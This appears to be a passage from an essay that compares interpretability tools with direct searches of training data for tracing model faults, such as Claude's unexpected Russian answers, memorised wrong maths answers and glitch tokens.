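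Finding those examples didn't strictly require the NLA. Software that identifies languages could search the training data for English prompts with answers in another language, without running Claude. Many of the matches would be legitimate, such as requests for a translation, but an investigator could remove most of those by filtering out prompts that contain words such as "translate" or "Russian". Reading a few of the remaining examples would probably show that the English was itself a translation.

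Reading examples at random would be much less practical. If 500 out of a million were faulty, an investigator would have to read about 6,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Searching the data is easy because the investigator knows which mismatch to look for, much as searching for "reward model" worked in the auditing game.

The CHIVE researchers found that Claude models told only about the behaviour could often guess the cause too. So the NLA's main contribution was probably to make one guess more convincing than its rivals before anyone searched the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the NLA's descriptions are better evidence than answers to leading questions, since a tool asked whether the user seems Russian may simply say yes. That's a fair point when comparing internal tools, but a search of the data doesn't have this problem either.

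Anthropic's staff, unlike outside users, could search the training data. The company's system card for Opus 4.6 lists a review of that data alongside behavioural tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied what they call "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 would work out that the answer to a maths problem was 24, write 48 instead, notice the mistake and then write 48 again. The researchers already suspected from the outputs that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers in its training data, and they used the NLA to investigate it.

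Data search is also well suited to this fault. An investigator could search for the problem's exact wording and check the recorded answer. To find other bad examples, the investigator could have a model solve every problem several times and flag those where its answers consistently differed from the recorded one. Some of the flagged recorded answers would be correct, so someone would have to check them, but this would be far less work than checking the whole dataset.

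### When does trying everything stop being cheap?

An outside search takes little work in all these cases because the list of things to try is short. A vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens, an image classifier has a fixed number of labels, and software can check every example in a dataset. An internal clue can reduce the work further, as it did for OLMo, but it is mostly useful for suggesting which list to search.

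How much it helped to look inside the model varied a lot. Glitch tokens went unnoticed for years, so the clue from the embeddings was very important. Testing a written label was a much easier idea to come up with, and Claude's Russian answers alone made it almost clear what was wrong with the data.

The number of candidates to test grows quickly when a fault depends on a combination of inputs. A commenter on the search for "unspeakable" tokens suggested that there may also be glitch phrases, sequences of ordinary tokens so improbable that they disturb a model in similar ways. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. Testing them all at ten queries a second would take eight years, and testing all longer phrases would be impractical. Counting rare pairs in the training data wouldn't narrow the search much, because most possible pairs never occur in any text and presumably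 do no harm. The individual tokens in a glitch phrase could also have normal embeddings, in which case the method that found " SolidGoldMagikarp" would miss the phrase.
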